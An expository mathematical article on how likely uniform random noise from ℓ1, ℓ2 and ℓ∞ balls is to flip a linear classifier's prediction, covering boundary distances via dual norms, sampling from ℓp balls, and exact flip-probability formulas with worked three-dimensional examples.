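# The probability that random noise from an ℓp ball flips a linear classifier's prediction

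## The classifier, the noise and the distance to the boundary

A linear classifier assigns a point to one of two classes by taking a weighted sum of its coordinates, adding a constant and checking the sign of the total. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both classify points this way. Random noise on the coordinates changes the total, and if the sign changes, the noisy point gets the other label. How often that happens depends on the point's distance from the boundary between the classes, the size of the noise and the shape of the region the noise comes from. The effect of the shape is less obvious, and much of the mathematics deals with it.

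Interest in the question grew out of a 2014 report by Szegedy and colleagues that deliberately chosen perturbations, hardly visible to a person, could change a neural network's classification of an image, although the same networks were far more robust to random noise. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, explained why a linear classifier should also be more robust to noise with no preferred direction than to chosen perturbations. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to noise shapes indexed by p, from 1 to ∞, and bounded the noise that a classifier tolerates in terms of the point's distance from the boundary.

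### What there is to compute

Write x for the point and d for the number of its coordinates. The classifier labels x by the sign of

f(x) = w·x + b = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd + b,

where the vector w holds the weights and the number b is the offset. At least one weight has to differ from zero, or every point gets the same label. The points with f(x) = 0 form the decision boundary. It is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general, and w stands at right angles to it. Fawzi and colleagues count a perturbation that lands exactly on the hyperplane as one that changes the label. The convention keeps the algebra tidy and does not affect any probability below, because a hyperplane has no volume.

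The margin m is the absolute value of f(x). It measures how much the weighted sum has to change before the label does, but it is not a distance. Multiply w and b by ten and every label stays as it was, while every margin grows tenfold. To get a distance one has to divide by some norm of w, and which norm depends on the noise. (Readers who know support vector machines should be careful with the word, since there "margin" traditionally means the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary.)

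The noise is r·v, where r is the noise radius and v is drawn uniformly from the unit ℓp ball (defined below), meaning that regions of equal volume in the ball are equally likely to contain v. The flip probability P is the probability that x + r·v gets a different label from x, and the task is to find P from w, b, x, p and r. If an ℓp ball of radius r is centred on x, P is the fraction of its volume on the other side of the hyperplane from x.

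P does not depend on the true label of x. If the classifier was wrong about x, a flip corrects the prediction, so P measures stability rather than the error rate. It also differs from the robust risk defined in *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), which is the probability, over the data, that at least one perturbation within a given size makes the classifier disagree with the true label.

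### Three shapes of noise

The ℓp norm of a vector v is

‖v‖p = (|v1|^p + |v2|^p + … + |vd|^p)^(1/p)

for finite p, and for p = ∞ it is simply the largest of the |vi|. The unit ℓp ball consists of all vectors whose ℓp norm is at most 1, and the ball of radius r is the same shape scaled by r.

For p = 2, the ℓp ball is the ordinary round ball. Rotating it doesn't change it, so noise is equally likely in every direction. If two classifiers have weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) and equal margins, the noise is equally likely to flip either one's prediction.

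For p = ∞ the ball is a cube, and each coordinate of the noise is uniform between −r and r, independently of the others. Engineers use this noise to model quantisation, which rounds each coordinate to the nearest of a set of levels. If the levels are Δ apart, the rounding error in each coordinate is between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so r = Δ/2. Franceschi and colleagues apply the model to images stored with only a few bits per pixel. The model is an idealisation because it treats the rounding error as independent of the signal, when the signal in fact determines the error.

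For p = 1, the ball in three dimensions is an octahedron with its corners on the coordinate axes. The absolute values of the coordinates can add up to at most r, so a big change in one coordinate leaves little for the others. Franceschi and colleagues describe the result as sparse noise and use it to model salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white and leaves most unchanged. Noise from the ℓ1 ball is only approximately sparse, because a uniform point of the ball has, with probability one, no coordinate equal to zero. In high dimension, it has many small coordinates and a few that are several times the average.

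Balls with the same radius allow different amounts of noise depending on p. In three dimensions with r = 1, the cube (p = ∞) has volume 8, the round ball (p = 2) 4.19 and the octahedron (p = 1) 1.33, and each contains the next. A higher flip probability for the cube at the same r may therefore reflect little more than its size. The choice of coordinates also matters, because rotating the axes changes the ball except at p = 2. An ℓ∞ result for an image described by its pixels therefore does not transfer to the same image described by its frequencies.

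### The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary

Before asking how likely a flip is, it helps to know when one can happen at all. That comes down to a distance. Let δp be the ℓp length of the smallest perturbation η that carries x onto the hyperplane. Because f is linear up to a constant,

f(x + η) = f(x) + w·η,

and so η reaches the hyperplane exactly when w·η = −f(x). In particular |w·η| has to equal m.

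Hölder's inequality limits how large |w·η| can be for a perturbation of given length:

|w·η| ≤ ‖w‖q ‖η‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

When p = 1, q = ∞, and the sum of the products |wi||ηi| is at most the largest |wi| times the sum of the |ηi|. When p = ∞, q = 1, and the sum is at most the largest |ηi| times the sum of the |wi|. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, we can rescale both vectors so that ‖w‖q = ‖η‖p = 1 and apply Young's inequality, |wi||ηi| ≤ |wi|^q/q + |ηi|^p/p. Summing over the coordinates shows that the sum of the products is at most 1/q + 1/p = 1.

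The dual norm of w, written ‖w‖q, is the largest value of w·v over all v in the unit ℓp ball. Any perturbation η that reaches the hyperplane satisfies m ≤ ‖w‖q ‖η‖p, so its ℓp norm is at least m/‖w‖q. The remaining step is to find a perturbation that reaches the hyperplane with exactly this norm.

- For p = 2, move straight towards the hyperplane, along w: η = −f(x)·w/(w·w).
- For p = ∞, move every coordinate by the same amount, each in the direction that brings f closer to zero: η = −f(x)·sgn(w)/‖w‖1, where sgn(w) replaces each weight by its sign.
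- For p = 1, spend the whole budget on one coordinate with the largest absolute weight. If that is coordinate k, it moves by −f(x)/wk and the others stay put.

For any other p the best perturbation moves each coordinate in proportion to |wi|^(q−1), again with the sign that brings f closer to zero. Substituting it into Hölder's inequality gives equality, and therefore

δp = m/‖w‖q

for every p from 1 to ∞.

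The distance formula predates the work on noise. Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, used a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in an arbitrary norm to fit a plane that minimises the total distance to the misclassified points. Franceschi and colleagues prove the formula without Hölder's inequality, by growing a ball around x until it touches the hyperplane. The ℓ∞ ball, a cube, first touches at a corner. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the ball's surface is tangent to the hyperplane at the point of contact, which fixes the proportions of η. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) treats the distance to a half-space, which is zero for points inside and follows the same formula for points outside. Zhao restates the formula for linear classifiers using the dual norm, and notes that the sign vector in the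 ℓ∞ case is also the direction of the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack on neural networks.

An example with w = (3, 2, 1), margin m = 2 and noise radius r = 1 illustrates the differences and will also be used for the probabilities. Any x and b with |f(x)| = 2 would work; here x is the origin and b = 2, so the label is positive. The figures are calculated directly from the formulas above and are not published results.

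| Ball | Dual norm of w | Distance δp | Shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ‖w‖1 = 6 | 0.333 | (−0.333, −0.333, −0.333) |
| ℓ2 | ‖w‖2 = 3.742 | 0.535 | (−0.429, −0.286, −0.143) |
| ℓ1 | ‖w‖∞ = 3 | 0.667 | (−0.667, 0, 0) |

For any vector w, ‖w‖∞ ≤ ‖w‖2 ≤ ‖w‖1, so the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is never greater than the ℓ2 distance, which is never greater than the ℓ1 distance. How much they differ depends on how evenly the classifier spreads its weight. If only one weight is nonzero, all three distances are equal. At the other extreme, if all 10,000 weights equal 1 and the margin is 100, the ℓ1 distance is 100, the ℓ2 distance is 1 and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01. Shifting every coordinate by 0.01 is enough to reach the boundary because the 10,000 small contributions all push in the same direction. Zhao considers this the cleanest explanation of why adversarial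 examples exist.

### Possible, probable and worst-case flips

If r is at most δp, no noise vector in the ball can cross the hyperplane, so P = 0. If r is greater than δp, the shortest perturbation that reaches the hyperplane lies strictly inside the ball, so the ball also contains a small neighbourhood on the far side. That neighbourhood has positive volume, so P > 0. The dual norm of the weights therefore determines when a flip becomes possible. In the example, all three shapes of noise can flip the label when r = 1, but only the cube can when r = 0.5.

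At r = 0.5, which is 1.5 times the threshold, a flip is possible but still unlikely. The hyperplane cuts a small tetrahedron off one corner of the cube. At that corner f equals 2 − 3 = −1, and it rises to zero at distances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1 along the three edges. The tetrahedron's volume is a sixth of the product of those lengths, or 1/36. The cube has side 1 and volume 1, so P is 1/36, or about 2.8 per cent.

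When the noise level is known, P at that fixed radius gives the probability of a flip. A designer often has the inverse problem of finding how coarse the rounding or how poor the sensor may be if flips are allowed with probability ε, say 1 per cent. The answer is the tolerated radius rε, the noise radius at which P first reaches ε. In the example, rε is 0.5 for ℓ∞ noise and ε = 1/36.

For a linear classifier, the two problems are inverses of each other. If r·v crosses the hyperplane, so does any longer step in the same direction, so P never falls as r grows. If r·v crosses, −r·v does not, because it moves f(x) further from zero. Since the ball is symmetric, P stays below one half for every r. Each ε between zero and one half therefore has exactly one tolerated radius. For ε of one half or more there is none, and Franceschi and colleagues set the radius to infinity.

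Their definition takes the smallest radius at which P is at least ε, whereas Fawzi and colleagues take the largest at which P is at most ε. For a linear classifier the two definitions differ only at ε = 0, where the largest radius with no flips is δp and the smallest radius with P ≥ 0 is zero. The noise also differs. It lies on the sphere in the 2015 paper and fills the ball in the 2018 paper. This hardly matters in high dimension, because almost all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. With d = 1,000, fewer than one uniform point in 20,000 lies within 99 per cent of the radius from the centre. In three dimensions, however, half of the points lie within 79 per cent of the radius, so formulas for the sphere would give wrong answers for the example.

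An adversary chooses the perturbation instead of drawing it at random, so he can flip the label as soon as r exceeds δp, because the ball then contains a point with the other label. In the example, he succeeds with a cube of radius 0.334, where random noise would almost never flip the label. Whether to use the worst case or the flip probability depends on where the perturbation comes from. For rounding error or a noisy sensor, the worst case can be far too pessimistic. A flip probability of one in a billion is no protection against a person who knows the weights, since he needs only the signs of w to find the corner of the cube that flips the label.

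## Reducing the problem to one random number

As defined so far, the flip probability is a fraction of a volume in d dimensions, and for an image d can run to many thousands. Most of that volume calculation is unnecessary, because the noise can only affect the label by changing a single weighted sum:

f(x + r·v) = f(x) + r(w·v).

Suppose f(x) is positive, so that it equals m. The label flips when r(w·v) ≤ −m, or equivalently when w·v ≤ −m/r. If f(x) is negative, the label flips when w·v ≥ m/r. The two events have the same probability, because the ball is symmetric about its centre and −v is therefore uniform whenever v is. In both cases

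P = Pr(w·v ≥ m/r).

Franceschi and colleagues make the same reduction and write the threshold as ‖w‖q δp/r, which is the same number because m = ‖w‖q δp.

The distribution of w·v depends on the weights, p and d, but not on x, b or r. To estimate flip probabilities for a whole test set, one can therefore draw many values of w·v once, sort them, and look up the threshold m/r in the same list for each point and noise radius.

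### What the symmetries of the ball give

Reflection through the centre has already removed the sign of f(x), and it is also the reason why P never exceeds 1/2.

The ball also stays the same if we flip the sign of a single coordinate. Changing the sign of v1 has the same effect on w·v as changing the sign of w1, so P depends only on the absolute values of the weights, and we can take them all to be non-negative. The same symmetry makes the coordinates uncorrelated. Flipping the sign of only v1 changes the sign of the product v1v2 but leaves its distribution the same, so its average is zero.

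When d is at least 2, the coordinates are uncorrelated, but they are independent only in the cube (p = ∞). In the ℓ1 ball, for instance, a large coordinate leaves little room for the others. In *A Probabilistic Approach to the Geometry of the ℓp^n-Ball*, Barthe, Guédon and colleagues (2005) prove a general statement of this kind, extending earlier results: the probability that several coordinates all exceed given sizes is at most the product of the separate probabilities.

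Swapping coordinates leaves the ball unchanged too, so every coordinate has the same variance, σ². Together with the lack of correlation, this gives the variance of the whole weighted sum:

Var(w·v) = σ²(w1² + … + wd²) = σ²‖w‖2².

The Euclidean norm of w appears here for every p, even when the noise comes from a cube or an octahedron. The dual norm ‖w‖q determines how much noise makes a flip possible, while σ‖w‖2, the typical size of w·v, determines roughly how much makes flips common. Dividing the margin m by the standard deviation of r(w·v) gives the standardised margin, z = m/(r‖w‖2σ).

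Rotation is a symmetry only when p = 2. In that case we can turn the ball until w points along the first axis, after which w·v is simply ‖w‖2v1. The flip probability becomes

P = Pr(v1 ≥ δ2/r),

and the weights have disappeared except through the distance δ2.

### Equal distances, different probabilities

For any p we can divide both sides of the inequality by the dual norm:

P = Pr(w·v/‖w‖q ≥ δp/r).

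For a fixed w, P therefore depends only on the ratio δp/r. But the random quantity on the left still depends on the direction of w, so a table of P against δp/r made for one classifier is not reliable for another.

We can see how big the difference is in three dimensions by comparing a classifier that uses only one coordinate with one that weights all three equally. In both cases, the boundary is at half the noise radius, so δp/r = 0.5. The probabilities below come from direct volume calculations, not published results.

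| Ball | P for w = (1, 0, 0) | P for w = (1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 25.0% | 7.0% |
| ℓ2 | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| ℓ1 | 6.3% | 22.7% |

The order reverses between the cube and the octahedron. With weights (1, 0, 0), the hyperplane is parallel to a face of the cube, and halfway in from that face it cuts off a thick slab. With weights (1, 1, 1), it cuts across a corner, where there is little volume. The octahedron has a corner in the direction (1, 0, 0) and a face in the direction (1, 1, 1), so there the weights (1, 1, 1) cut off more volume.

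In high dimension, the gap can become enormous even between two classifiers that require the same ℓ∞ budget from an adversary. If only the first weight is nonzero, the cube's flip probability at δ∞/r = 0.5 is 25 per cent for every d, because only the first coordinate matters (Franceschi and colleagues give this classifier as the case in which the problem becomes one-dimensional). With 10,000 equal weights and the same δ∞/r, a flip requires the average of 10,000 independent uniform numbers between −1 and 1 to reach 0.5. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, the probability of this is below 10^(−500).

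### Drawing a uniform point from the ball

Sampling v from the cube is easy because each coordinate can be drawn independently and uniformly from [−1, 1]. For other shapes, drawing points from the cube and discarding those outside the ball quickly becomes impractical as the dimension grows. In ten dimensions, the ℓ2 ball fills about 0.25 per cent of the cube, and the ℓ1 ball fills one part in 3.6 million.

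A better method builds v from independent random numbers. Draw g1, …, gd independently, each with density proportional to exp(−|t|^p). Then draw Z from the exponential distribution with mean 1 (Z has nothing to do with the standardised margin z). Barthe and colleagues prove that

v = g/(|g1|^p + … + |gd|^p + Z)^(1/p)

is uniform in the unit ℓp ball. To see why, it helps to treat the direction of v and its length separately.

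The direction comes from an older result, which Schechtman and Zinn, in *On the volume of the intersection of two Lp^n balls*, used to estimate how much of one ball lies outside a multiple of another. The joint density of the gi is a product of the separate densities, so at a point t it is proportional to

exp(−|t1|^p) × … × exp(−|td|^p) = exp(−‖t‖p^p).

The density of g at a point t depends only on the ℓp norm of t. If we divide space into thin shells between one ℓp ball and a slightly larger one, the density is practically constant within each shell. A point g that falls in a given shell is therefore uniform there, and its direction g/‖g‖p has the same distribution in every shell. So the direction is independent of the length ‖g‖p and has the distribution we want for v.

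(Schechtman and Zinn describe g/‖g‖p as uniform on the surface of the ball. This is right if the probability of a patch of surface means the share of the ball's volume between that patch and the centre. As Prochno, Thäle and Turchi (2018), in *Geometry of ℓp^n-balls*, explain, that share agrees with surface area when p is 1, 2 or ∞, but for other p it does not. For noise that fills the ball, volume is the correct choice.)

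It remains to check that v has the right distribution of lengths. Shrinking the unit ball by a factor ρ multiplies its volume by ρ^d, so a uniform point has ‖v‖p ≤ ρ with probability ρ^d. Including the exponential variable Z gives v this distribution. Let S be the sum of the |gi|^p. Each |gi|^p has a gamma distribution with shape 1/p, and independent gamma variables with the same scale add up to another gamma variable, so S has a gamma distribution with shape d/p. Since Z is a gamma variable with shape 1, the ratio S/(S + Z) has a beta distribution and is below u with probability u^(d/p). The length of v is this ratio to the power 1/p, so it is at most ρ with probability (ρ^p)^(d/p) = ρ^d.

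The construction depends on ‖t‖p^p being a sum with one term per coordinate, because the exponential turns that sum into a product of densities. Most convex shapes lack this property. Prochno and colleagues give the example of the region |x1| + x2² ≤ 1, which looks similar to an ℓp ball but has no such representation. Barthe and colleagues consider it hopeless to look for an exact construction for a general convex body, and point to Markov chain methods, which approximate the uniform distribution.

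As a recipe for finite p, the method has four steps.

1. For each coordinate, draw a gamma variable with shape 1/p and scale 1, raise it to the power 1/p and attach a random sign. The result is gi.
2. Draw Z from the exponential distribution with mean 1.
3. Add Z to the sum of the |gi|^p, take the p-th root and divide every gi by it. The result is v.
4. Compute w·v and count a flip if it is at least m/r.

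Step 1 draws normal variables with variance 1/2 when p = 2, and exponential variables with random signs when p = 1. Suppose p = 1 and the draws are g = (0.7, −1.2, 0.1) and Z = 0.5. The absolute values of g add up to 2, so the divisor is 2.5 and v = (0.28, −0.48, 0.04). With the weights (3, 2, 1) from the earlier example, w·v is −0.08, which is far from the threshold of 2, so this draw does not flip the prediction.

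Instead of using Z, one can draw U uniformly from [0, 1] and set v = U^(1/d) g/‖g‖p, which gives the length the right distribution directly. Prochno and colleagues show that the two versions agree. The version with U has the practical advantage that multiplying all the gi by a constant doesn't change v. The scale does matter in the version with Z, and papers use different scales. *Weighted p-radial Distributions on Euclidean and Matrix p-balls* (2021) warns that different normalisations lead to different factors in these representations. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model for Frame Representation* (2009) uses the density proportional to exp(−|t|^p/p). This multiplies the sum of the |gi|^p by p, so Z needs mean p instead of 1. Prochno and colleagues use the same density but keep the exponential with mean 1. For p above 1, their formula therefore gives points slightly too close to the surface,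 though the error is negligible unless the dimension is small.

### The standard deviation of one coordinate

The same representation gives σ with very little calculation. Rearranged, it reads

g1 = v1(S + Z)^(1/p).

The two factors on the right are independent. For gamma variables, the ratio S/(S + Z), which determines the length of v, is independent of the total S + Z, and the direction of v is independent of both. We can therefore square both sides and take averages separately:

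E(g1²) = σ² × E((S + Z)^(2/p)).

A gamma variable with shape a and scale 1, raised to the power k, has average Γ(a + k)/Γ(a), where Γ is the gamma function, the extension of the factorial for which Γ(n + 1) = n!. On the left, |g1|^p has shape 1/p. On the right, S + Z has shape d/p + 1. In both cases k is 2/p, and solving for σ² gives

σ² = Γ(3/p)Γ(d/p + 1) / [Γ(1/p)Γ((d + 2)/p + 1)].

Barthe and colleagues derive the average of any power of |v1| differently, by integrating over slices of the ball perpendicular to the first axis. Their formula reduces to this one when the power is 2.

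We can check the formula in three familiar cases. For p = 2, Γ(3/2)/Γ(1/2) is 1/2 and the remaining ratio is 2/(d + 2), so σ² = 1/(d + 2). For p = 1, Γ(3)/Γ(1) is 2 and the remaining ratio is 1/((d + 1)(d + 2)), so σ² = 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)). As p goes to infinity, Γ(3/p)/Γ(1/p) tends to 1/3 and the other ratio to 1, so σ² tends to 1/3. This matches the cube, where each coordinate is uniform between −1 and 1 and so has variance 1/3.

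For the running example with w = (3, 2, 1), m = 2 and r = 1, these formulas give the following figures.

| Ball | σ² | σ for d = 3 | Standard deviation of w·v | Largest possible w·v | Standardised margin z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 1/3 | 0.577 | 2.160 | 6 | 0.926 |
| ℓ2 | 1/(d + 2) | 0.447 | 1.673 | 3.742 | 1.195 |
| ℓ1 | 2/((d + 1)(d + 2)) | 0.316 | 1.183 | 3 | 1.690 |

The threshold of 2 is less than one standard deviation from the centre for the cube and almost 1.7 for the octahedron. Computing a probability from z requires either the exact distribution of w·v or, in high dimension, a normal approximation.

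### Why equal radii are not equal amounts of noise

For large d, σ is approximately proportional to d^(−1/p). It falls like 1/d for the octahedron (p = 1) and like 1/√d for the round ball (p = 2), and stays constant for the cube (p = ∞). Balls of radius 1 can therefore have very different values of σ, depending on p.

This is consistent with the fact that nearly all the volume of every ℓp ball lies close to its surface. Prochno and colleagues state that, for a uniform point v in the unit ball, d(1 − ‖v‖p) tends to an exponential variable with mean 1 as d grows. The typical gap between v and the surface is therefore about 1/d for every p, and in high dimension the noise has an ℓp norm of almost exactly r. But closeness to the surface is measured in the ball's own norm, so a point of the cube is near the surface as soon as one of its coordinates is near 1 or −1. With thousands of independent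 coordinates this is almost certain to happen, even though about half of them lie between −0.5 and 0.5.

We can compare the shapes by the typical Euclidean length of v, which is σ√d because the average squared length is dσ². For d = 3,072, the number of values in a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, that length is 32 for the cube, about 1 for the round ball and 0.026 for the octahedron. Noise from the cube is therefore more than a thousand times as long as noise from the octahedron with the same radius. Since the balls are nested, we learn very little about whether a classifier copes better with sparse noise from finding that it tolerates a larger radius of ℓ1 noise than of ℓ∞ noise.

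Comparing the shapes is fairer when their radii give the same rσ, the standard deviation of the noise in one coordinate. The standardised margin z is then also the same for every shape, whatever the weights.

Experiments on image classifiers offer some indirect support. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained and tested neural networks on images with random noise from ℓp balls. They picked the radii by hand, aiming for a significant and comparable loss of performance in a standard model. For the CIFAR datasets, whose images are the size just mentioned, their largest radii were 200 for ℓ1, 5 for ℓ2 and 0.15 for ℓ∞. The first is over 1,300 times the last, but multiplied by σ the three radii come to 0.092, 0.090 and 0.087. The largest radii for p = 5, 10 and 50 all come to about 0.095. (These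 products follow from the formula above; the paper does not give them.) So when the radii were chosen by their effect on a network, the noise had nearly the same standard deviation per coordinate for all these values of p.

I wouldn't rely on this too heavily, because the smallest radii in the same study match less well.

They are 12.5, 0.25 and 0.005, which give 0.0058, 0.0045 and 0.0029, so the largest result is twice the smallest. The networks are also not linear, and choosing radii by hand does not measure whether the flip probabilities are equal.

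Even for a linear classifier, noise from different balls can have the same σ but give different values of P. The clearest example is a classifier with a single nonzero weight in high dimension. At a standardised margin of z = 3, its flip probability is zero under noise from the cube, because a uniform variable always lies within 1.73 standard deviations of its mean. The probability is about 0.13 per cent under ℓ2 noise and about 0.7 per cent under ℓ1 noise, where a single coordinate is occasionally much larger than the rest. These values follow from the distribution of one coordinate in each ball. When a classifier spreads its weight over many coordinates, the differences in shape largely average out, and P depends almost entirely on z.

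## Exact flip probabilities for the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls

The flip probability is P = Pr(w·v ≥ t), where t = m/r is the margin divided by the noise radius. P has an exact formula for each of the ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls, but the formulas take very different amounts of computation. With 3,072 weights, the ℓ2 formula takes one call to a standard function, the ℓ1 formula has at most 3,072 terms, and the ℓ∞ formula may have 2^3071 terms.

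The signs of the weights do not affect P, so we assume that every weight is positive or zero. We also assume that t is positive, since at t = 0 the boundary passes through x and P is 1/2.

### The round ball

For p = 2, let h = δ2/r = t/‖w‖2. By rotational symmetry, P is the fraction of the unit ball's volume that lies in a spherical cap, the part of the ball beyond a hyperplane at distance h from its centre.

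To find its volume, cut the ball into thin slices parallel to the hyperplane. The slice at height u is a ball with one dimension fewer and radius √(1 − u²), so its volume is proportional to (1 − u²)^((d−1)/2). P is the integral of this expression from h to 1, divided by its integral from −1 to 1. Substituting y = 1 − u² gives

P = ½·I(1 − h²; (d + 1)/2, 1/2).

Here I(x; a, b) is the regularised incomplete beta function, the fraction of the integral of y^(a−1)(1 − y)^(b−1) over [0, 1] that comes from y below x. The factor ½ appears because u and −u have the same y and only one lies in the cap.

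When d is odd, the formula reduces to a polynomial in h. In three dimensions it is

P = (1 − h)²(2 + h)/4.

The running example has w = (3, 2, 1) and t = 2, so h = 2/3.742 = 0.535 and P = 0.137.

P can also be found from a table of Student's t distribution, since it equals the probability that a t variable with d + 1 degrees of freedom exceeds h√(d + 1)/√(1 − h²). In the example, the threshold is 1.265 with 4 degrees of freedom, which again gives 0.137.

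The formula for noise on the surface of the ball is easy to confuse with this one, but it has (d − 1)/2 where this one has (d + 1)/2. In three dimensions the surface formula reduces to (1 − h)/2 and would give 0.233 for the example. For large h, the error from using the surface formula matters even in high dimension. Zero weights do not change h, but their coordinates still count toward d, because noise in those coordinates adds to the total norm, which the radius limits.

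For d = 3,072 and h = 0.5, P is about 10^(−194). A program that subtracts the probability of no flip from 1 will return zero, because double-precision numbers have only about 16 significant digits. Calling the beta function with the arguments above avoids the subtraction. At h = 0.7, P is smaller than the smallest positive number that double precision can represent, so the program must compute the logarithm of P instead.

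### The cube

For p = ∞, the largest value of w·v is ‖w‖1, at the corner (1, 1, …, 1). Measure the noise from that corner by setting yi = 1 − vi, so that each yi lies between 0 and 2. Then w·v = ‖w‖1 − w·y, and the label flips when

w·y ≤ c, where c = ‖w‖1 − t.

If we first ignore the condition that no yi exceeds 2, the points with non-negative coordinates and w·y ≤ c form a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle or tetrahedron. Its edges along the axes have lengths c/w1, …, c/wd, so its volume is c^d/(d!·w1w2…wd).

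Part of this simplex may lie outside the cube. The points with y1 > 2 form a smaller simplex of the same shape, with c − 2w1 in place of c, and likewise for every other coordinate. Subtracting all these pieces removes points twice if two of their coordinates exceed 2, so we add those points back, subtract the points with three such coordinates, and so on, following the inclusion-exclusion principle.

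Each set of coordinates in the calculation corresponds to a corner s of the cube, with si = −1 for the coordinates in the set and si = +1 for the rest. The reduced value of c is w·s − t. Dividing the total by the cube's volume, 2^d, gives

P = Σ over s of (s1s2…sd)·(w·s − t)₊^d / (2^d·d!·w1w2…wd),

where (a)₊ is a if a is positive and zero otherwise. Only corners on the far side of the hyperplane contribute.

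In the running example, the corner (1, 1, 1) has w·s = 6 and contributes 4³ = 64. The corner (1, 1, −1) has w·s = 4 and contributes −2³ = −8. The corner (1, −1, 1) lies exactly on the hyperplane and contributes nothing, and the other five are on the near side. The denominator is 8·6·6 = 288, so

P = 56/288 = 7/36 = 0.194.

Halving the noise radius doubles t to 4. Then only the first corner remains, with 2³ = 8, so P = 8/288 = 1/36, which matches the earlier tetrahedron calculation. Setting t = 0 is a useful test for a program because the result should be 1/2. Here it gives (216 − 64 − 8)/288 = 1/2.

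Marichal and Mossinghoff (2008), in *Slices, Slabs, and Sections of the Unit Hypercube*, prove the formula by this inclusion–exclusion argument and trace its history. They trace the case of equal weights back to Laplace. Pólya, working on a question from statistical mechanics in his 1912 dissertation, found the volume of a central slab, the part of a cube between two parallel hyperplanes equally far from the centre. For noise in the cube, the slab |w·v| ≤ t has probability 1 − 2P, so his result also gives the flip probability. For a general half-space, Gerber (1981), in *The Volume Cut Off a Simplex by a Half-Space*, points to a derivation in Kendall's 1961 textbook on n-dimensional geometry. That is earlier than Barrow and Smith's 1979 publication, which Marichal and Mossinghoff believe was the first. Several others, including Marichal and Mossinghoff, have since rediscovered the result.

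A zero weight makes the denominator zero. Dropping that coordinate and reducing d by one fixes this, because the noise coordinates in the cube are independent. Doing the same for the other two balls would give the wrong probability. With weights (1, 0, 0) and t = 0.5, dropping the two zero-weight coordinates would raise the octahedron's probability from 6.3 to 25 per cent.

A tiny weight causes trouble for the same reason, since the sum must be almost zero to offset the tiny denominator. Dropping a weight wi changes w·v by at most wi, so the true P lies between the probabilities that the remaining weights give at the thresholds t + wi and t − wi. If these two probabilities are close enough, no further calculation is needed.

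### What the cube formula costs

The sum has one term for each corner beyond the hyperplane. If t is close to ‖w‖1 there may be only one, but for small t there are nearly 2^(d−1), or about half a billion for d = 30. In *Shallow Sections of the Hypercube*, Pournin (2021) studies the areas of the cuts themselves and faces the same growth. His proofs cover hyperplanes that separate one or two corners from the rest, and he says the cube's exponential combinatorics make deeper cuts difficult to treat.

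The sum is much shorter if many corners share the same value of w·s. With d equal weights, w·s depends only on how many signs are negative, so d + 1 terms are enough. Integer weights help in a similar way. Multiply out

(x^w1 − x^(−w1))·(x^w2 − x^(−w2))·…·(x^wd − x^(−wd)),

and the coefficient of x^k is the sum of the signs s1s2…sd over all corners with w·s = k. For w = (3, 2, 1) the product is x^6 − x^4 − x^2 + x^(−2) + x^(−4) − x^(−6), and the first two terms are the 64 and the −8 of the example. For 3,072 weights between −127 and 127, as in a classifier stored with 8-bit integers, this leaves fewer than 400,000 possible values of k. *An FPTAS for the Volume of a V-polytope* (2016) notes that this kind of dynamic programming takes polynomial time when the weights and the threshold are integers of moderate size.

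Even a short sum can give a useless result in double-precision arithmetic, because its terms alternate in sign and can be far larger than their total. For example, with 100 equal weights and t = 0, the answer is exactly 1/2, but the largest term after division by the denominator is about 4 × 10^15. Rounding that term alone can cause an error of about a quarter, and several other terms are of similar size. Exact integer or rational arithmetic avoids the problem but requires handling very long numbers.

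For general weights, no exact method is likely to avoid exponential running time altogether. *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988) showed that finding the exact volume of a polyhedron is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a standard hard counting problem. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (Gunluk, 2026) restates this result in the form needed here, which is that the problem is #P-hard even for a unit cube cut by a single half-space with integer weights. #P is the class of counting problems in which each proposed solution is quick to check. A fast algorithm for any #P-hard problem would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, and hardly anyone expects one to exist.

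This applies directly to flip probabilities. With u = y/2, the noise becomes uniform in the unit cube, and P is the volume of the part where

w·u ≤ (‖w‖1 − t)/2.

In the example this is the region 3u1 + 2u2 + u3 ≤ 2, with volume 7/36.

The hardness result concerns exact answers for arbitrary weights, including integers with many digits, and does not rule out good approximations. Gunluk gives a deterministic algorithm whose answer is never too small and exceeds the volume by at most a chosen fraction ε. It enlarges the cube until the volume of the cut-off part can be estimated accurately from the number of points with integer coordinates inside it, then estimates that number with a known method for counting knapsack solutions. For d weights of at most L bits, it needs on the order of (d³/ε)·(log(d/ε) + L)^4 operations. Ando and Kijima had already given an approximation scheme for the same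 problem, with a different dependence on d and L. Because the error is relative to the volume, such algorithms suit very small probabilities, though their polynomial running time can still be long.

### Pólya's integral

Pólya also wrote the volume of the slab as an integral over a single variable, which is often the most practical way to compute P for the cube. It starts from a classical identity. For a fixed number a, the integral

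(2/π) ∫ from 0 to ∞ of sin(tx)·cos(ax)/x dx

equals 1 if |a| < t and 0 if |a| > t. Put a = w·v and average over the noise. The right-hand side becomes the probability of the slab, 1 − 2P. On the left, the average of cos(x·(w·v)) is a product with one factor for each coordinate, because the coordinates of the cube are independent. A coordinate uniform between −1 and 1 contributes the factor sin(wi x)/(wi x), and so

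P = ½ − (1/π) ∫ from 0 to ∞ of (sin(tx)/x)·Π sin(wi x)/(wi x) dx.

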